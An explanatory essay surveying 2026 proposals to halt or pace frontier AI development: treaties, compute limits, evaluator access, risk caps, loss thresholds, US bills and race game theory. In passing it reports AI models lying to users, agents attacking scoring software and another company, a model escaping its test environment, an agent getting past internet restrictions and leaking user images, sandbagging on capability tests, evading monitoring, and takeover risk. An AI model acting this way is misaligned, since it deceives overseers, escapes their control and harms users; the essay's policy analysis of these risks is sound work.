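Training an AI model adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks. Nobody can set these weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved even much easier problems. People can still word requests so that models ignore their safeguards, and models still cheat at tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts.

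The incidents of July 2026 fit this account. They are good evidence that nobody can yet show superintelligence to be safe, but weaker evidence that it would be deadly, because faults in today's models do not indicate how often a better-tested successor would fail. An estimate of 10% is therefore much easier to defend than the near-certainty in the book's title. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom MIRI quotes, has called a 10% risk within 20 years "a reasonable number", though he has also said his own estimate is above 50%.

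Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the causes. People could not learn this way from a superintelligence that had taken control, because it would stop them from correcting it. Scher and colleagues compare their proposed treaty with the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, which most people credit with limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built the bomb. A treaty against superintelligence would have to prevent every such exception.

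Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Nobody can test that prediction safely. Smaller failures may come first, and people can study them, as they could after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. But if the prediction is right, experience with weaker models will leave researchers badly prepared.

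The most disputed claim is that safety research cannot catch up without a halt. Scher and colleagues think it has made little progress, while AI systems that do research themselves could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. The researchers also know of no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for a clear warning may act too late. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as which models people train.

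Amodei and Carlsmith hope that AI will speed up safety research too. Scher and colleagues accept that automated alignment research might work, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Neither side can prove its case, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

Even if safety research is falling behind, a halt makes sense only if it lowers the total risk. Scher and colleagues argue that governments already take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill far fewer people. But a country can usually forgo another nuclear plant at little risk, whereas without superintelligence people will keep dying of disease and remain exposed to wars and pandemics. Their proposed treaty would also give up the American lead in AI, expose secrets to inspectors,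 hurt financial markets and create opportunities for authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks but consider them smaller than the danger of racing ahead.

### What the proposals would forbid

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. The letter relied on companies to stop voluntarily, and they ignored it. The Internet Governance Project's sceptical article *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) remarks that three years later "humans are still around". Human survival would refute a prediction of extinction by 2026, but the letter's supporters were worried about systems stronger than those of 2023.

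*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met, rather than for a set period. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right.

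The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, supports AI tools that help people solve problems. The prohibition would apply to superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. But the statement does not specify how far below that level developers must stop, so a company could keep building stronger models and claim that none was superintelligent yet.

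Scher and colleagues would stop development much earlier. Their treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work;
- below 10²², developers need no permission.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty would bar anyone from training another model on that scale but would let people keep using existing ones.

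Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that suits AI. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years, so a hidden cluster of that size could not quickly train a prohibited model. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower limit in their book, with monitoring for anyone who has more than eight of the best chips of 2024. Their website has a similar draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers say they are not policymakers and know little international law.

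Limits on chips would become less effective over time if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to five after one year and below one after three, and inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or inspection harder. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

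Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips and check that any permitted training used only approved methods. A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. It leaves open which research to ban, so nobody can yet say how much useful science would be lost.

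In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal agency had safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

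Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". MIRI's much narrower definition requires AI to be substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. Under the bill's wording, a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale are superintelligent.

### When development could resume

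| Proposal | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Six months | End of the period |
| Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Possibly decades | Years of success in solving alignment problems, consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring |
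| Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced AI | Until the new agency is ready | Federal rules and a review process |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Permanent | None |

The scientific consensus needed to lift a prohibition is hard to define when experts' estimates of the risk range from below 1% to above 90%. The prohibition might never end if a few respected dissenters could block a restart, but if a bare majority were enough, development could resume while 40% of experts still expected disaster.

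Public support is a separate requirement, because people might refuse even a safe superintelligence if they feared for their jobs or their freedom. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. This is good evidence that the public has not consented so far. The statement leaves open whether a poll would be enough to show consent later or whether people would have to vote, and in which countries.

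Carlsmith warns that demanding proof of safety ignores what another year of waiting would achieve. Suppose the risk from AI has fallen to 1% and falls by a further tenth each year. Waiting another year would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, saving an expected 8 million living people. About 60 million people would die during that year, many of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. If civilisation also faces a background risk of 0.1% a year, the wait would not improve its chance of survival. A government that kept waiting for proof after that would worsen both civilisation's chance of survival and the prospects of people now alive.

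Most halt advocates at MIRI do not require proof of safety before development resumes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* sets the standard at "justified confidence" that development can resume without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues say leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of halts of different lengths, and they accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. They want a treaty that could last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, but that governments could end early. They also expect governments to need years to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentrated power, even if researchers solve alignment quickly.

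A demanding standard also gives some protection against bad estimates. Suppose evaluators put the risk at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that their methods are worthless and the true risk is 50%. The overall risk is then 5.9%, and spending a year checking the methods could be well worth it. Carlsmith's approach can take this into account, provided the evaluators are honest about how wrong they might be. Much of the disagreement about standards is therefore about how far to trust the people who estimate the risk.

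A halt may also have to end early because it is failing. Carlsmith calculates that if AI methods kept improving at their recent rate during a pause, a secret project with a tenth of a leading developer's compute could catch up with that developer in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, and thinks limits on compute could hold for at least a few years, but doubts they could hold for decades. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

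Somebody also has to judge whether it is safe to restart development. Within one country, a company could submit its evidence to a neutral regulator, as aircraft makers do. This is much harder between rival countries. To check an American model, international inspectors might need its developer's most valuable secrets, and Carlsmith thinks the US government would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass them on. Countries could agree to share everything, but the leading country would then lose its advantage. A treaty that simply forbids development avoids this problem until its members want to restart.

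A permanent ban would remove the need to make that judgement. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that in practice no ban would be effective enough to last for ever.

### What researchers would do during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares would first use a halt to enhance human intelligence, because they think even the smartest people alive are not smart enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith worries that this would take a long time and that greatly enhanced people, like AI, might seek power for themselves. Enhanced people would also probably have to experiment on real AI systems at some point, so governments would still have to decide which experiments to allow. Yudkowsky accepts some technical work in the meantime, and Carlsmith notes that he has supported research into how models work internally.

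Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, alignment researchers could presumably study existing models, because they would stay in use. But researchers could not train a stronger model to test whether a safety method still worked on it. Even a medium-sized training run could use only approved methods, so a researcher with a new idea for training safer models might have to wait for permission to try it.

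The reason for such strictness is that safety research can also make AI more capable. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori goes as far as calling all alignment work capabilities work. He works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. One reader objected in the essay's discussion that a tool for finding a model's knowledge of bomb-making would help researchers remove that knowledge but would not help them teach the model calculus. The example refutes Amadori's general claim, but it does not help a regulator much, because other safety methods do improve capabilities and someone would have to assess each one.

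Scher and colleagues see a problem with Carlsmith's plan to use a halt mainly for alignment research by AI systems. Systems strong enough to solve alignment may already be too dangerous to build. An early halt could therefore leave researchers with systems too weak to help, while a later one would mean accepting more risk first.

### Halt advocates on the milder plans of 2026

When Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, news outlets around the world reported that the company was urging a global pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that Anthropic had only said it would be good for the world to have the option. When CNN asked Anthropic's Jack Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or pause, he began by saying, "We're going to keep building it." OpenAI's leaders soon wrote something similar to Anthropic's statement, in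 a post that also repeated their plan to build an automated AI researcher. ControlAI thinks the companies are deliberately vague so that they can sound cautious to worried employees and politicians while promising investors speed.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think Anthropic's proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" either. ControlAI was right about what the companies had written, but its theory about their motives is harder to establish. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, but refused to stop alone, would probably write much the same thing.

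ControlAI also predicted that Amodei might speak less against a pause but that little would change in practice. By December he had gone further and proposed a law to slow development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think his law would still allow dangerous progress. Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

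Amadori's essay explains why some halt advocates would reject even a strict plan to slow down. He thinks a race to superintelligence can end in war, extinction or permanent dictatorship. A country about to lose may attack first, and developers trying to win will cut corners on safety. If the winner manages to control its superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else. A slower race would still carry all three dangers, so he believes countries must be able to know at all times that nobody is trying to build superintelligence.

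In its research agenda, MIRI is almost as pessimistic about the alternatives to a halt. It compares four possible futures and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every one without an eventual halt. But it recommends starting with an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development if governments decide to. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for much the same preparation, and people could sign it without wanting a halt at the time.

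One of Amadori's readers argued that a ban would be at least as vulnerable to competition as the plans he rejects, because if a single secret project succeeded, the winners would be people willing to break international law to build superintelligence. A defender of the ban replied that this problem was decades away, but conceded that a ban would not work indefinitely. On that view, a ban buys time, as pacing does, but its supporters hope to gain decades rather than a year or two.

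## Proposals to pace development

Pacing would also provide more time, while letting companies continue to train models. To limit the pace, a government has to choose what to measure and find people who can check it inside the companies.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of frontier companies published in July, now has 1,386 signatures. Its only request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, and it specifies no speed, date or trigger. The signers argue that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, that society may then need more time, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

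The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that to survive, people must coordinate to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the plan works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

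### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

The first proposal is to place outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Evaluators would not slow development by themselves, but without them a company has little reason to believe a rival's promise to slow down.

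Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. For example, competition law generally restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, though compliance would be much harder to verify.

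Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published after Amodei's essay, still describes this as a plan, under which evaluators from several organisations will have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has meanwhile started publishing three measures of its work: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. A regulator would need such figures for most of the limits described below. But a company that measures itself can choose flattering definitions, so the figures will be more useful once outsiders can check them.

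On 30 November Anthropic went further and put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 employees are moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, so investors did not seem to mind the delay (Parekh, 2026).

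Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimates, it now makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in three months. But the delay applies to pretraining, so Anthropic could presumably keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning in the meantime.

According to Ortutay, Amodei wants a law that would require testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, and would put evaluators inside every frontier company. It would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This last rule would make the pace of capability development depend on the pace of safety work, so if safety work stalled, development above the thresholds would stop.

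### OpenAI's ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also wanted limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". In a separate post, quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew.

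OpenAI also wants companies to show they have suitable safeguards each time their models cross a capability threshold. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, points out that the plan is less detailed than Anthropic's and does not mention a role for government.

A ceiling of this kind limits how far AI may get ahead of people but not how fast companies may reach that point, so they could race to the ceiling and wait there. It would slow development only if someone decided when to raise it and refused to do so early. OpenAI has not said who would decide.

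In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and said the pause had hurt it competitively. According to 凤凰网, that pause followed several incidents. In one, an AI agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images.

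### Four rules a government could impose

The most detailed plans for a US law come from the AI Futures Project. A week after the employees' statement, Lifland and colleagues set out four options. They propose starting with the simplest, a temporary stop, and later replacing it with rules that work better but take longer to prepare.

#### A temporary stop

One proposal is a temporary stop, during which the government forbids companies to improve their frontier models, including those they use only internally. It could do this by letting companies use their chips only to serve outside customers and making them leave the rest idle. Auditors would need to confirm that every working chip was serving a customer, which is much simpler than judging what a research project is for. A company could still get around the rule by generating large amounts of training data just before the stop began and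 using it as soon as the stop ended. Its staff could also keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose a stop with almost no preparation, but they regard it as a stopgap.

#### Minimum shares of compute

Companies could resume training, but they would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, compared with 19% in Larsen and Dean's example.

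Auditors would have to check that the customers were real and that nothing useful for training came back from them. Lifland and colleagues would, for instance, forbid a company from selling compute to a friendly firm and buying back training data produced with it. They would also forbid the company from training on records of what its customers did.

The safety share is harder to enforce, because most research improves both safety and capabilities. The company would therefore have to publish the code and results of everything it did with that compute, rather than have auditors separate the two kinds of research. A company that used its safety share for capabilities research would be paying for work its rivals could use. But companies might keep their best methods out of any research they had to publish, which would make it less relevant to their real models. Lifland and colleagues would start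 with a share of about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share to 25% once the system worked.

Westover and Sheffield would distinguish directly between safety and capabilities research. They would exempt work that uses very little compute, because they aim to limit most capabilities research rather than all of it. This keeps the rule manageable, but it could miss a better training method that a researcher devises with little compute.

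Fixed shares also weaken over time, because companies keep buying chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, then after about 20 months 5% of its compute will equal 50% of what it has today. Lifland and colleagues also point out that a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, when the time is less valuable, so they would adjust the shares as capabilities rose.

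That gives companies a reason to make their models do badly on capability tests. Auditors could uncover this by briefly training a model on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden abilities. But even honest measurement is becoming difficult. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

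#### A nine-month lag

As an alternative to minimum shares, Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would barely slow companies if AI is improving slowly, since a nine-month-old model would be almost as good as the newest one, but it would slow them much more if AI is rapidly improving itself and older models are far behind. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect.

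The lag has two other advantages. It delays the point when an AI system is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably get to use a model before it helped build the next one, the reverse of what happens now.

Auditors would have to review what a company's models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but a company could mislabel capabilities work as one of these. Lifland and colleagues would drop the exceptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

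Anthropic's 14-day wait is a rule of the same kind, but nine months is almost twenty times as long, and three times as long as the 90 days at the upper end of Amodei's proposal.

#### A cap on assessed risk

Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best of the four if the government ran it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid any company to exceed a maximum risk. In their example, each of three frontier companies is allowed an average risk of about 1% a month.

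This is a very high risk. Lifland and colleagues themselves mention that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If each of the three companies ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total chance of a takeover would be about 42%, close to the 40% that their example assumes for a country that acts alone and stays ahead of China. If the rule stretched those 18 months to 30, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60%. The government would therefore have to tighten the monthly cap as development took longer, or also cap the total risk.

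A risk cap has the advantage of rewarding safety itself. If a company caught its current model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one, a limit on compute would not require the company to respond. Under a risk cap, the assessors would raise their estimate of the risk, and the company would have to withdraw the model or find a fix before carrying on. A company could also earn permission to move faster by choosing a design that people can monitor more easily, even if it is less efficient.

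To make such estimates, assessors would need to see nearly everything, including training plans, security, how models behave, and who inside the company has the authority to switch one off. Companies would press them to find the risk low. Because experts disagree so widely about the danger, the choice of assessors could largely decide the result. A hostile government could appoint people who would punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute limit applies to every company alike. The closest existing equivalents are METR's reviews of Anthropic, which do not quantify the risk. In Gan's model, a ceiling on monthly risk can raise the total risk if safety research achieves little.

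The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether strong limits would help today, but they are confident that such limits should begin once AI has fully automated software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. All of them would like the government to try a mild version now, such as reserving 5–20% of compute for safety, so that auditors and companies can practice before the rules have to work.

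### What to measure

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed limiting models by their pretraining loss, which he calls log-perplexity. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −log(probability) over the pieces that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct next piece a 37% chance, and one with a loss of 0.69 typically gives it a 50% chance.

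OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that they had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

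METR fitted a line to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. There may therefore be little time to agree on a limit of this kind above 0.70, though the new trend is based on a few months of models and could easily change.

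Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of the same compute, which a limit on compute alone would miss. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers loss for that reason, though he is not sure it is the right measure for pacing. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

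Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites his example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss but very different scores on an index of general capability. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models follow.

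| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure by changing how they train a model or format the test. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones, such as training the model to predict several words together instead of only the next one, might have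 an innocent explanation. Auditors would then have to review the company's training methods and try to bring out the abilities that the measure had missed.

His third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, and OpenAI's agents attacked the software that scored them. This seems a serious problem if only loss is limited, but it would matter much less if reinforcement learning were limited too.

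Pachocki had already conceded several of these points. He proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea. He also said companies would find it hard to compare their figures. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two loss curves fall but not how low they are. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare one set of texts for every company to test on.

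Larsen and colleagues worry more about the overhang. While a limit on loss was in force, researchers would keep discovering better training methods, and a company could use all of them at once when the limit rose. A thief could also pass them to a rival. Other ways of slowing down also create an overhang. Minimum shares leave companies with compute that they can quickly move back to research, and a nine-month lag leaves them with stronger models that they have not yet used for research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, partly because a government could lift it gradually. But they suspect that reinforcement learning alone could turn present models into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a limit on loss would not hold development back for long.

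Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data on these measures with OpenAI and other companies. Several measures are harder to game than one, but the rule would also have to specify what to do when they give conflicting results. The ability to evade monitoring is also hard to test, since a model that is good at it may also be good at hiding it. Lorica would similarly watch, in 2027, how much of the work on new models AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

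### Bills before the US Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law limited the speed of AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with speed, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Amodei proposes, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. So far it is only a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill, and it has one Republican backer.

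Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This could slow releases considerably, but it would have less effect on models that companies use internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Sanders and Casar's bill would go much further than either by banning superintelligence and pausing the most advanced work.

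The bills' chances depend partly on the new Congress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats, whose leaders want to pass a bill, take control of both houses in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto any bill that Congress passes.

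Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, its measures might come late. Most would start 18 months after enactment, so if the Act became law in the middle of 2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. In the AI Futures Project's example, full-speed development also takes 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, though the project is highly uncertain about the real speed.

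## Rivalry and the problem of slowing alone

Even a law that took effect in time would bind only companies within reach of the American government. A company or country that slows down while its rivals carry on may lose its lead without making anyone much safer, so many people who want slower progress do not want to be the first to slow down. The strength of this argument depends on how rivals would respond and how long a lead lasts.

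### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, although both would have been better off cooperating. People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries would each prefer that both go slowly, but each expects to gain by rushing.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt the stag if they expect the other to help, and the hare otherwise. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends largely on what the hunters expect of each other. Carlsmith thinks AI development may be closer to this game, in which cooperation is easier to achieve.

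He imagines a country that expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if both go slowly. The country would rather lead the world than have its rival lead it, and it ranks the balance of power that would result from both going slowly between those two.

Which game this is depends on how the country values the outcomes. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and the outcome in between at 0.75. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The country's expected values are then as follows.

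| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the rival holds back, the country should too, because a 90% chance of a payoff of 0.75 is better than a 50% chance of a payoff of 1. If the rival rushes, the country should also rush. When the rival sees its position the same way, this is a stag hunt, and mutual restraint is stable without enforcement as long as each side trusts the other to hold back.

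The conclusion depends on how much the country fears its rival. With these risks, mutual restraint stays stable if a world led by the rival is worth more than about 11% of a world the country leads. Below that, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so a government that thinks life under its rival would be almost as bad as extinction will rush even if it accepts all of Carlsmith's figures. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argues that the winner of a race may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If he is right, losing is less frightening and restraint is easier to sustain. But his conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest is too strong when the rival is already rushing, as in the right-hand column of the table.

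*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that fear of catastrophe may not stop a race that has begun, because a risk both rivals share can have no effect on their decisions. If everyone faces a 60% risk of catastrophe whether or not a second country joins the race, joining changes only who wins.

Joining the race may also add danger. If both countries finish their systems and each could fail independently, everyone survives only if neither does, which has a 20% chance by Carlsmith's figures. Rushing after the rival is then worth 0.15 to the country, less than the 0.20 it gets by holding back, and mutual restraint is the only stable outcome.

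Mutual restraint fails if one player denies the risk. A government that sees no danger values rushing alone at 1 and mutual restraint at only 0.75, so it rushes. It also has no reason to sign a treaty, because it considers a race just as good as restraint and expects the benefits sooner. Its rival then rushes too, even if it believes every warning about extinction, because its opponent is certain to rush.

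Milder doubts about the risk can also prevent voluntary restraint. Suppose a government thinks the risk from rushing is lower than 50%, but agrees that mutual restraint would cut it by four fifths. With the values above, it will hold back voluntarily only if it puts the risk at about 29% or more. At 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it would rather rush while its rival waits, though it would still prefer mutual restraint to a race. Such a government needs an enforceable treaty rather than trust alone.

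### Races between companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race between companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what other writers call advanced AI. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". If more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

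When more than a certain number of companies compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dropping out would not protect a company, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit it anyway. In an article from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda say this may explain why some executives invest billions in AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. An executive can sincerely want a rule that slows every company and still race until there is one.

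Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but the same threshold determines whether they make the industry safer. They lower the risk when there are only a few companies, because the companies spend enough of them on safety, and raise it when there are many. A limit on each company's compute could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few competitors. The model gives some support to mergers and to a cautious public project, though mergers would also concentrate power.

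Competition can delay a release as well as hasten it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may release its system prematurely to gain the advantage of being first, or wait too long so that it can learn from a rival's mistakes. Premature release is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar, as those of today's frontier companies broadly are.

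Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that a company can help everyone, including itself, by credibly committing to go more slowly. Its rivals then have less to fear from it and can slow down too. Making the commitment credible is difficult, since the company will be tempted to break it whenever a rival pulls ahead.

### OpenAI shelves a model

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of slowing alone. A company can burn a lead, which means spending the time it is ahead on safety without letting anyone overtake it, so a three-month lead gives it at most three months. It can also drop out of the race and let others pass. It might do this because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe, or because it hopes to reduce pressure on the others. It could go on publishing safety research, but the companies still racing would be as dangerous as before.

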